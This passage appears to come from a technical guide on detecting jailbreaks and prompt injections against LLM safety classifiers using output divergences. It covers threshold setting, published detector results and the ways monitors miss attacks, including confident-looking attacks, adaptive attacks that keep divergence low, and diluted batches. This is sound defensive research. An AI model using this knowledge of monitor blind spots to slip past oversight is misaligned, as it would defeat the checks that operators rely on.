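All three divergences rank small changes alike, so the choice of measure matters less for flagging these inputs than for flagging large changes. A KL threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.0125 for Jensen-Shannon or Bhattacharyya.

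Rare labels are the exception. If the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.01 to one in a million, KL(P‖Q) is 0.082, while JS is 0.003 and BD is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.05, a detector using KL would count this output as changed, although only one percentage point has moved. A detector using JS or BD would count it as stable. JS and BD are better for testing near-equality because a change in a tiny probability won't make an otherwise stable output count as changed. There is little reason to prefer one over the other.

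Noise in the score limits all three measures. With 20 sampled answers per input, JS averages 0.025 even when the two underlying three-label distributions are identical. That is twice the threshold of 0.0125, so most stable attacks would look changed. Reducing the average to a tenth of the threshold would take about 400 answers per input. With exact probabilities, the only noise comes from rounding and differences between runs. The operator can measure the latter by submitting the same unaltered inputs twice, and should set the threshold well above the resulting divergences.

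If a classifier is overconfident, its output hardly changes for benign inputs either, so this test can flag them too. A higher temperature magnifies these small changes, but it does the same for attacks, so it helps only if benign logits change more than attack logits.

A detector that flags low scores can also lower its threshold only so far, because no divergence or entropy can be below zero. For the digits with the square trigger, Gao and colleagues found that clean images had a mean entropy of 0.196 bits with a standard deviation of 0.074, which puts zero only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. Under their normal approximation, no positive threshold could have a false positive rate below about 0.4%, and when they tried 0.05%, the formula gave a negative threshold. If a safety classifier's divergences on benign inputs cluster at zero, even a false positive rate of 10% may be impossible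 to achieve.

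## Comparing an output with a stored or uniform reference

A detector can score an input by comparing the classifier's output with a fixed reference, either the uniform distribution or outputs stored from ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need an altered copy of the input. Researchers designed most of these scores to find inputs unlike the model's training data, such as a street photograph given to an animal classifier. An attack may or may not be unlike the training data.

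### Entropy under another name

Let U be the uniform distribution over K labels, so that every u_i is 1/K. Then

KL(P‖U) = Σ p_i ln(K p_i) = ln K + Σ p_i ln p_i = ln K − H(P)

where H(P) is the entropy of P. Since ln K is the same for every input, this score ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of entropy. An operator who already logs entropy gains nothing by adding it. The score is zero when the classifier is completely undecided and ln K when one label is certain.

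Detectors usually treat a low score as suspicious, on the assumption that classifiers give less confident outputs for unfamiliar inputs. The AutoDAN jailbreaks in Chen and colleagues' tests didn't follow this pattern.

The reverse order measures something else:

KL(U‖P) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p_i

Every label now has the same weight, 1/K, however improbable it is. The logarithm of the rarest label is the largest in size, so that label dominates the score:

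| Output | KL(P‖U) | KL(U‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.704 | 0.934 |
| (0.949999, 0.05, 0.000001) | 0.900 | 4.522 |
| "Unsafe" lowered further, to one in a billion | 0.900 | 6.825 |

Each tenfold drop in one label's probability adds (ln 10)/K to KL(U‖P), which is 0.768 for three labels, while KL(P‖U) hardly changes.

In terms of the logits z, the reverse score is

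KL(U‖P) = ln Σ exp(z_j) − mean(z) − ln K

For a confident output, the first term is close to the highest logit, so the score is roughly the gap between the highest logit and the average one. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, almost all the logits in that average belong to tokens unrelated to the verdict. With two or three labels, the score might help find outputs that give "unsafe" a suspiciously low probability, if the classifier's smallest probabilities are reliable.

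### KL matching

A uniform reference treats every undecided output as unusual, although indecision is normal for some labels. An image classifier with 1,000 labels often splits its probability between two similar breeds of dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed a method called KL matching, which allows for this:

1. Run the classifier on a set of ordinary inputs.
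2. Group the inputs by the label that the classifier predicts. The true labels aren't needed.
3. Average the output distributions in each group, which gives one stored average per label.
4. For a new input, compute KL(P‖D) for every stored average D, with the new output P first.
5. Take the smallest of these values as the score, and flag the input if it is above a threshold.

Suppose a safety classifier's average output for prompts it labels controversial is (0.25, 0.65, 0.10). A detector based on confidence might flag a new prompt with exactly this output because its top probability is only 0.65, but KL matching gives it a score of zero.

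Averaging also makes infinite values unlikely. If one of 1,000 safe prompts has a probability of 0.05 for "unsafe", the average for that label is at least 0.00005, so it stays above zero without the operator having to choose a minimum.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared KL matching with two simpler scores on image classifiers trained on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places365 (365 scene classes). The first score is the maximum probability, where a low value marks an input as suspicious. The second is the maximum logit. It can change while the probabilities stay the same, so no divergence between output distributions can reproduce it.

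Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the ImageNet comparison with a different network and 14 sets of unfamiliar images. These are the average AUROCs from both papers:

| | ImageNet (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Places365 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | ImageNet (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
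| Maximum logit | 0.872 | 0.858 | 0.730 |
| KL matching | 0.887 | 0.858 | 0.789 |

The 0.852 for maximum probability looks like a mistake, because the six individual results average 0.838. KL matching beats the maximum logit in the first column only because of one test set of computer-generated blobs, where KL matching scored 0.99 and the maximum logit 0.79. On the other five sets, the maximum logit averages 0.89 and KL matching 0.87.

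Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that KL matching and the maximum logit perform similarly, but that KL matching is less convenient because it needs extra data. They used the maximum logit in the rest of the paper. Yang and colleagues found the maximum logit clearly worse than both alternatives. They trained only the final layers of their network, which may have affected the size of the logits.

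In the 2023 results, KL matching's advantage over maximum probability was small on average but varied a lot between test sets. KL matching had the higher AUROC on nine of the 14 sets, including images of textures (0.832 against 0.769). Maximum probability was better on four, including arachnids (0.767 against 0.695). At a false positive rate of 5%, KL matching detected 30% of the unfamiliar images on average, maximum probability 22% and maximum logit 10%. Two methods that Yang and colleagues trained specifically for the task had higher AUROCs (0.824 and 0.842).

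Yang and colleagues also object that the number of stored probabilities grows with the square of the number of labels. A thousand labels require a million probabilities, but a three-label safety classifier needs only nine. They also warn that any classifier's averages will match the ordinary test inputs too well if the researcher computed the averages from those same inputs. With only one input per label, each input would match its own average perfectly.

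### Smallest divergence or sum

KL matching keeps only the smallest divergence. Gomes and colleagues tested whether adding up the divergences from all the stored outputs works better, and whether Fisher-Rao distance works better than KL. They computed a separate set of typical outputs for each measure. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each version flagged at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over eight sets of images, for a network called DenseNet:

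| Training data | Fisher-Rao, sum | KL, sum | Fisher-Rao, smallest | KL, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 65.6% | 65.3% | 61.4% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 20.7% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 62.3% |

Switching from KL to Fisher-Rao gains less than one percentage point when the sum is used, while switching from the smallest value to the sum gains up to nine points. The pattern was the same for a second network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the two sums flagged about 57% and 56% and the two smallest values 49% and 46%. The smallest-value results for Fisher-Rao also hold for BD, since the two rank outputs in the same order.

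The sum may work better because it measures something different. Gomes and colleagues flag an image when the sum is low. Suppose there are ten labels and the typical output for each gives that label a probability of 1. A fully confident output is at distance zero from one typical output and at the maximum distance, π, from the other nine, for a total of 28.3. A uniform output is at distance 2.50 from each of the ten, for a total of 25.0. The detector therefore flags the uniform output, much as an entropy-based detector would.

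For KL the connection is exact in a simple case. With the stored averages D_1 to D_K first, the identity from the section on JS divergence gives

(1/K) Σ KL(D_k‖P) = JS(D_1, …, D_K) + KL(M‖P)

where M is the mean of the stored averages. The JS term is the same for every input, so the sum ranks inputs by their divergence from the single distribution M. If every label's average has the same shape, with 0.90 on its own label and the rest spread evenly, M is uniform and the sum ranks inputs by KL(U‖P). With P first, the sum ranks them by entropy instead. Adding up divergences from stored averages can thus bring the operator back to a uniform reference.

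This may also explain why summed Fisher-Rao distance improved only slightly on maximum probability. Across six combinations of network and training data, the average AUROC was 0.857 for summed Fisher-Rao distance and 0.848 for maximum probability. Gomes and colleagues tuned the temperature for their score on a separate set of unfamiliar images, while maximum probability used the ordinary softmax.

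### Rényi divergences on text generators

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) compared several measures on models that write text. They tested translation models on related languages (such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish) and on medical, legal and news texts. They also tested a customer-service chatbot on other kinds of conversation.

Their detector has two versions. The uniform version computes the divergence from the uniform distribution at every output token and averages the values. The stored version averages the token distributions into one distribution for the whole text, then finds the smallest divergence between this distribution and those stored for individual training inputs. Enlarging the stored set beyond about 1,200 inputs made little difference.

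Both versions use either Fisher-Rao distance or a Rényi divergence, whose order α sets the weight of rare tokens. For a uniform reference, the Rényi divergence becomes

D_α(P‖U) = ln K − ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

A low order α makes the powers p_i^α more equal. At order 0.1, probabilities of 0.90 and one in a million become 0.99 and 0.25, so the rare token counts for a quarter as much as the common one instead of almost nothing. When α is very large, only the highest probability matters. With a uniform reference, the familiar scores are special cases, since order ½ ranks outputs by BD, order 1 by entropy and infinite order by maximum probability.

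The worked distributions show the effect:

| Order | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.949999, 0.05, 0.000001) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.336 | 3.6 |
| ½ | 0.431 | 0.735 | 1.7 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.704 | 0.900 | 1.3 |
| Infinite | 0.993 | 1.047 | 1.05 |

At order 0.1, the near disappearance of "unsafe" more than triples the score, but at an infinite order the score rises by only 5%.

These are the AUROCs on the three kinds of test:

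| | Other languages | Other subjects | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, uniform reference | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fisher-Rao, uniform reference | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Rényi, stored references | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fisher-Rao, stored references | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Maximum probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The Rényi divergence was at least as good as Fisher-Rao distance in every column. With stored references, orders close to zero did best. The 0.10 advantage over Fisher-Rao on conversations probably comes from the choice of order, because at order ½ both measures give the same nearest reference and the same ranking of inputs.

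An order close to zero turns out to be close to KL with its arguments swapped. For any order between 0 and 1,

D_α(R‖P) = α / (1 − α) × D_(1−α)(P‖R)

Darrin and colleagues put the stored reference R first and the new output P second. When α is close to zero, however, the right-hand side is roughly α × KL(P‖R), so the detector ranks inputs almost as KL(P‖R) would. KL matching also puts the new output first. Both methods give the highest scores when the model assigns high probability to words or labels that were improbable on ordinary inputs.

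A uniform reference was better for detecting other languages, and stored references were better for conversations. Stored references also did better on BLOOMZ, a larger, instruction-following model. The researchers tested it on translating German, which its developers had not deliberately included in training. The Rényi divergence had an AUROC of 0.71 with stored references and 0.58 with a uniform reference, compared with 0.59 for maximum probability.

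The printed rule for the uniform version flags text when its divergence from uniform is high, which means the model was confident. Darrin and colleagues describe the same score as the model's uncertainty, which is the opposite, so anyone who reuses it should check its direction. The rule could still be right for translation. When given Catalan, the Spanish model often copied the sentence instead of translating it, and it may have given each copied word a very high probability.

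A detector that flags unusual outputs can also remove good ones. With the threshold set so that about 80% of ordinary inputs would pass, the stored Rényi detector removed 63% of texts about unfamiliar subjects. Many of these were texts that the model translated well, so average translation quality among the texts it kept fell from 43.3 to 37.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation.

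### What carries over to two or three labels

None of these experiments used a safety classifier. The image classifiers had at least ten labels and the text generators had vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, so their outputs could be unusual in many ways. When a classifier has only two labels, one probability determines its whole output, and a stored average output adds only one more number.

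Suppose a two-label classifier has stored averages of (0.98, 0.02) for safe prompts and (0.03, 0.97) for unsafe ones. KL matching then gives its highest scores to outputs between the two, which a confidence-based detector would also flag. The two methods differ mainly at the extremes, where KL matching has an undesirable effect. A prompt with a probability of 0.9999 for "safe" scores 0.020, higher than the 0.016 for a prompt with 0.95, only because the classifier is more confident than usual.

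A third label makes the averages more informative, but not about the attacks that matter most. Take a classifier with these stored averages:

| Predicted label | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Controversial | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

An attacker finds a prompt that the classifier labels safe with a probability of 0.99. Another user asks a harmless question that happens to contain violent words, and the classifier is less sure:

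| Prompt | Output | Smallest KL to an average | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.99, 0.007, 0.003) | 0.003 | 1.037 |
| Harmless question | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.447 | 0.353 |

KL matching flags the harmless question and misses the attack at any threshold between 0.003 and 0.447. A detector that flags outputs close to uniform makes the same two errors. Switching measures doesn't help, since the JS divergence and BD between the attack's output and the safe average are both only 0.0009. The attack's output is normal for a safe prompt, so those three probabilities don't show that it is an attack.

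An operator should measure AUROC only on attacks the classifier labels safe, since those are the ones that get past it. Including attacks the classifier already labels unsafe can make the divergence score look useful when it adds nothing. If the missed attacks have the same outputs as ordinary safe prompts, the AUROC is 0.5. If they make the classifier more confident than usual, a detector that treats low confidence as suspicious will have an AUROC below 0.5. A stored or uniform reference can help only with attacks that leave the classifier unsure.

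Including more of the classifier's output in the comparison may provide more evidence. For a guard model that answers in words, the total probability of all non-label outputs can serve as a third entry. Suppose the average output for safe prompts is (0.989, 0.010, 0.001) for "safe", "unsafe" and everything else. A prompt injection makes the model start to follow an instruction in the text, and the output becomes (0.70, 0.01, 0.29). The KL divergence, with this output as the first argument and the average as the second, is 1.40. If both distributions are renormalised over the two labels, it falls to 0.0007, and the comparison would miss the attack.

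An output can also be unusual in more ways when each harm category has a separate score, as long as the operator doesn't force the scores to sum to one. In a test by Hendrycks and colleagues on images that could have several labels, applying softmax to the logits and using the maximum probability lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

For these scores, storing individual outputs, as Darrin and colleagues do, can reveal more than storing an average for each category. Suppose the stored inputs include the film frame from OpenAI's guide, with scores of 0.86 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence, and a harmless picture, with 0.01 for both. A new image scores 0.01 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence. Each score matches a stored one, but the combination is unusual, and the sum of the two KL divergences is 1.08 even for the nearer of these two inputs. The operator would have to test whether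 attacks produce such combinations more often than harmless inputs do.

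## Choosing a measure, setting a threshold and testing the detector

An operator should choose the reference distribution before the measure, because the reference determines whether a high or a low score is suspicious. The right one depends on how the attacks are likely to affect the classifier:

| Likely effect of an attack | Reference distribution | Suspicious score |
|---|---|---|
| It works only in its exact wording | Output for an edited copy | High |
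| It controls the verdict whatever else the text contains | Output after adding a plainly harmful request | Low |
| It gives probability to a label that ordinary inputs almost never get | Stored average | High |
| It leaves the classifier undecided | Uniform distribution | Low |

None of these comparisons will detect an attack if the classifier's output for it looks like the output for an ordinary safe prompt and changes in the same way when the prompt is edited.

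Before seeing any results, the operator should write down which direction counts as suspicious, then check that choice on known attacks. If the AUROC is well below 0.5, reversing the rule helps only against similar attacks, because the jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues tested did not all shift the chatbot's confidence in the same direction.

### Which divergence to use

The choice of measure makes little difference for small changes, for attacks that completely reverse the verdict, or for two-label outputs compared with a uniform reference. It matters more when the probability of a rare label changes, when a distribution contains zeros, or when the operator has to add scores together.

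KL with the test output first is the best choice for finding new probability on a label that the reference treats as nearly impossible. Suppose the average output for ordinary safe prompts is (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) for safe, controversial and unsafe. Two new prompts differ from it in different ways:

| Label that gains probability | Output | KL(P‖Q) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001) | 0.085 | 0.015 |
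| Unsafe | (0.93, 0.02, 0.05) | 0.262 | 0.017 |

KL is three times as high for the second prompt, while JS is almost the same for both. But KL is a poor choice if the probabilities are rounded, sampled or incomplete, or if harmless rewordings often change the smallest probabilities by large factors. The operator can check for such changes by rewording a few hundred harmless prompts. If the attack suppresses a label instead of adding one, the operator should put the edited copy's output first in KL.

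JS is the better choice when the reference may contain zeros, when the two outputs have no natural order, or when a single number must compare the outputs for several copies of a prompt. It loses this advantage when the attacks only slightly change the probability of a rare label, or when the operator wants to rank the most extreme inputs for review.

The Bhattacharyya distance (BD) is useful for adding up scores over independent harm categories, but less so if the categories overlap. It is also useful for measuring how much two distributions overlap, for example to bound how often someone could correctly guess which one produced a label. The Hellinger distance or the square root of JS is better for adding up scores over time.

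Computing all the measures takes very little compute, so an operator can try every combination of settings and keep the one that performs best. Four scores, three temperatures and two references make 24 detectors. If all 24 were useless and their errors were independent, the best AUROC on 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs would still average about 0.58. The operator should therefore choose the detector on one set of inputs and measure its performance on another.

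### Setting the threshold from benign inputs

A published threshold, such as JailGuard's 0.02, rarely suits another detector, because scores depend on the classifier, its labels, the temperature and the floor. The operator should instead decide what false positive rate, α, is tolerable and find the score that this share of benign inputs exceeds. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this rule as

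τ = Q_{1−α}({s(x) : x in C})

where τ is the threshold, C is a set of benign inputs, s(x) is the score of input x, and Q_{1−α} is the quantile that a share α of the scores exceed. With 10,000 benign inputs and an α of 1%, τ is the score that exactly 100 of them exceed. If low scores are suspicious, the operator uses the score that 1% of the inputs fall below.

A small set of benign inputs gives an unreliable threshold. With 200 inputs and an α of 1%, only two inputs lie above the threshold, and the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 10,000 inputs, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

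The benign inputs also have to resemble the real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, allowing a false positive rate of 5%, then tested the thresholds on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. A detector called MTK, which compares a chatbot's internal state for a prompt with its states for 1,600 example prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chatbot. The small Dolly sample can't explain the increase, because chance alone would rarely raise the rate above 9%. MTK doesn't use output distributions, but a divergence detector with a threshold from curated prompts could fail in the same way.

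Real traffic contains some attacks, which can make the threshold too high. Suppose 10 of 10,000 logged inputs are attacks and have the ten highest scores. If α is 1%, 100 inputs score above the threshold and only 10 of them are attacks, so the attacks have little effect. If α is 0.1%, all ten inputs above the threshold are attacks. The threshold then rises to the highest benign score, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught at the intended false positive rate. The operator should therefore read the highest-scoring inputs and remove any attacks before setting the threshold.

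### How many flags are attacks

The share of flagged inputs that are attacks is called precision. It depends on the attack rate π as well as on the true and false positive rates, TPR and FPR:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example with 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks:

| Attack rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Precision |
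|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

At one attack per 1,000 inputs and a false positive rate of 1%, about 11 of every 12 flags are mistakes. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47.4%. The AUROC is the same in the first two rows because it doesn't depend on the attack rate.

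A precision of 8% may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second, slower check, but not if it blocks the user. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision for a range of attack rates, since operators rarely know the true rate. It also suggests checking only the most consequential requests, where attacks are likely to be more common.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of their tool use. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%. Changing the proportion of difficult benign cases moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, so any precision reported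 there would be much higher than in a service where attacks are rare.

### Comparison with simpler scores

A divergence detector is useful only if it improves on the numbers the classifier already provides. In the earlier example, KL was high for the second prompt, but the probability of "unsafe" had also risen from 0.0001 to 0.05. A low threshold on that probability would have flagged the prompt without a divergence calculation.

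The operator should compare the divergence with the plain probability of "unsafe" and with entropy, using only inputs that the classifier labels safe. Each score gets its own threshold, set to give the same false positive rate, and the best score is the one that catches the most attacks. A divergence that performs worse alone may still help when combined with the other scores. To test this, the operator can fit a logistic regression, which combines several scores into one probability, with and without the divergence. If including the divergence doesn't catch more attacks on new data, the operator can leave it out.

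### Detectors trained on token probabilities

A trained classifier can use much more of the output than a single divergence can. The detector that Candogan and colleagues built, Single Pass Detection, records −ln p for the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions in a chatbot's answer. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of examples, then classifies the prompt from these 250 numbers. The table shows the share of prompts it flagged:

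| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks | 99.75% | 99% |
| AutoDAN attacks | 100% | 95.75% |
| PAIR attacks (refined by another language model) | not tested | 79% |
| PAP attacks (persuasive rewordings) | not tested | 84% |
| Benign instructions | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| Benign factual questions | 0% | 11.65% |

The detector also worked, though less well, when it used only the five most probable tokens at each position, which is all that some commercial interfaces return. With GPT-4, it flagged 85% of attacks and 9.5% of benign prompts.

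Candogan and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between Llama 2's outputs and its average output for benign prompts. Benign prompts scored between 0.03 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.21, and GCG attacks scored between 0.2 and 0.5. A KL threshold high enough to pass every benign prompt would therefore miss every GCG attack. The support vector machine caught nearly all GCG attacks on the same chatbot, so the probabilities contained enough information to detect them, but reducing those probabilities to a single KL value discarded it.

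The disadvantage of a trained detector is that it depends on its training examples. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG attacks caught 98% of other GCG attacks but no AutoDAN attacks, and a version trained only on AutoDAN caught no GCG or PAIR attacks. The full detector also flagged 67.6% of benign programming prompts, a type missing from its training data, until Candogan and colleagues added 200 of them, which reduced the figure to 8.6%. A divergence needs no attack examples, so it may do better against a new kind of attack if the attack affects the output in the way the operator expects.

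An operator who can read the chatbot's internal states can do even better by using them instead of token probabilities. When Candogan and colleagues did this on Vicuna, the share of benign prompts flagged fell to 0.25% for instructions and zero for questions. Detection of PAP attacks fell from 84% to 64%, but detection of the other three kinds of attack rose.

### SENTRY

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, propose a detector called SENTRY that needs no attack examples. It works as follows:

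1. The chatbot writes the first ten tokens of its answer.
2. If they contain a refusal phrase, SENTRY treats the attack as unsuccessful.
3. Otherwise, it computes −ln p for each token and takes a weighted average. A token gets more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence more.
4. It flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

The score that Rubenbauer and colleagues call an entropy uses only the probability of the token the chatbot chose. Because the chatbot always chose the most probable token, the score measures confidence. On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for benign prompts and 0.44 for jailbreaks, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.64.

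These are the F1 scores for SENTRY, for the same average without weights and for a small guard model:

| | SENTRY | Unweighted average | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The weights improved results on Llama 3 and Mistral, made no difference on Llama 2 and worsened results on Vicuna, where typical scores were slightly lower for jailbreaks than for benign prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues think the method needs a chatbot with thorough safety training, which Vicuna lacks. The comparison is unfair to Llama Guard, which was given only the first ten tokens of each answer and normally needs more.

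The main tests used only 50 prompts of each kind. SENTRY caught every jailbreak on Llama 3 8B, but with 50 attacks the true detection rate could be as low as 94%. The threshold is a more serious problem because Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of benign scores, so about a quarter of ordinary prompts exceed it. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.4% of flagged inputs would be attacks, even if SENTRY missed none.

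### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A detector can look excellent if all the benign test prompts are plainly harmless. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt. At several layers, they converted the model's internal state at each token into a distribution over the next token and computed its entropy. Their best feature for Llama 3.1 8B was the share of token-to-token steps at which the entropy fell.

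At layer 22 of 32, this feature had a mean AUROC of 0.941 for separating harmful requests from two collections of ordinary benign prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which are worded similarly to harmful requests. The mean AUROC fell to 0.348, so the feature usually ranked a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a harmful one. For one collection of harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.09.

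Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the feature reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They don't expect the same collapse in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine. They may be right about the average false positive rate, but the hardest cases for a safety classifier are legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or crime, and the people who ask them could receive most of the false flags. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on such prompts separately. The test is also limited because Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful requests would have worked as jailbreaks.

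Averages over several kinds of attack can hide failures in the same way. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC that missed most attacks of a particular family at a low false positive rate. They recommend reporting each family's detection rate at a stated low false positive rate, along with the false positive rate on realistic traffic, and using AUROC only as a supplement.

They also found that changing a detector's stored examples to catch more of one family could make it catch fewer of another. A stored average could have a similar weakness, so it makes sense to recompute the average from several random samples of benign inputs and check whether the results change.

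Finally, the test should include data from a source not used to build the detector. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on a collection of artificial agent records and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, although one type of detector reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on that benchmark alone.

### Informed attackers and pooled inputs

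Attackers who know how a detector works can often defeat it, as Free Jailbreak Detection's AUROC of 0.476 showed, but this isn't always easy. Candogan and colleagues tried to make GCG attacks on Llama 2 that also kept the KL divergence from benign outputs low. None succeeded within 500 steps, while ordinary GCG attacks usually needed 20 to 300. However, the experiment covered only one search method and one chatbot.

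An attacker often has to try many prompts before one succeeds, and the failed attempts are evidence of the attack. For this reason, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes examining incoming prompts in batches. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution, in this case recent prompts and a set known to contain no attacks. The proposed test uses the chatbot's internal states, but an operator could apply the same idea to divergence scores.

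Suppose a detector flags 1% of benign inputs and only 10% of one attacker's prompts. If the attacker sends 200 prompts, the detector flags about 20, compared with about two for an ordinary user who sends as many. Investigating every account with at least ten flags in 200 inputs would catch this attacker more than 99% of the time. If false flags were independent, it would wrongly select about one ordinary user in 25,000. In practice they are not independent, because someone writing a crime novel may trigger the detector repeatedly, so the true rate would be higher.

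Pooling works much less well when attacks make up a tiny share of the batch. Let ε be that share, and suppose attacks score two standard deviations higher than benign inputs on average. The average score of the batch then rises by 2ε standard deviations, while its random error is 1/√n standard deviations for n inputs. For the rise to be three times the random error, the batch needs

n = (3 / 2ε)²

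inputs. That is 56 if a fifth of the inputs are attacks, 22,500 if 1% are, and 2.25 million if 0.1% are. Grouping inputs by account, or by similar wording, is therefore far more effective than pooling all traffic, because it raises the share of attacks in some of the batches.

Computing one divergence between the batch's average output and the benign average has the same weakness. If benign inputs average (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and attacks average (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the JS divergence between these averages is 0.078. A batch with 1% attacks averages (0.897, 0.053, 0.05), and its JS divergence from the benign average is about 0.00002. When the attack share ε is small, the JS divergence is roughly proportional to ε².

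An operator who tests a batch every hour with a 1% false alarm rate will get a false alarm about every four days. A batch alarm also does not show which inputs caused it. The two-sample test in the 2026 paper addresses this by identifying the features of the internal states that differ most from those in benign traffic. In a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, these features separated prompts that placed the request in an elaborate scenario from prompts that made it directly.
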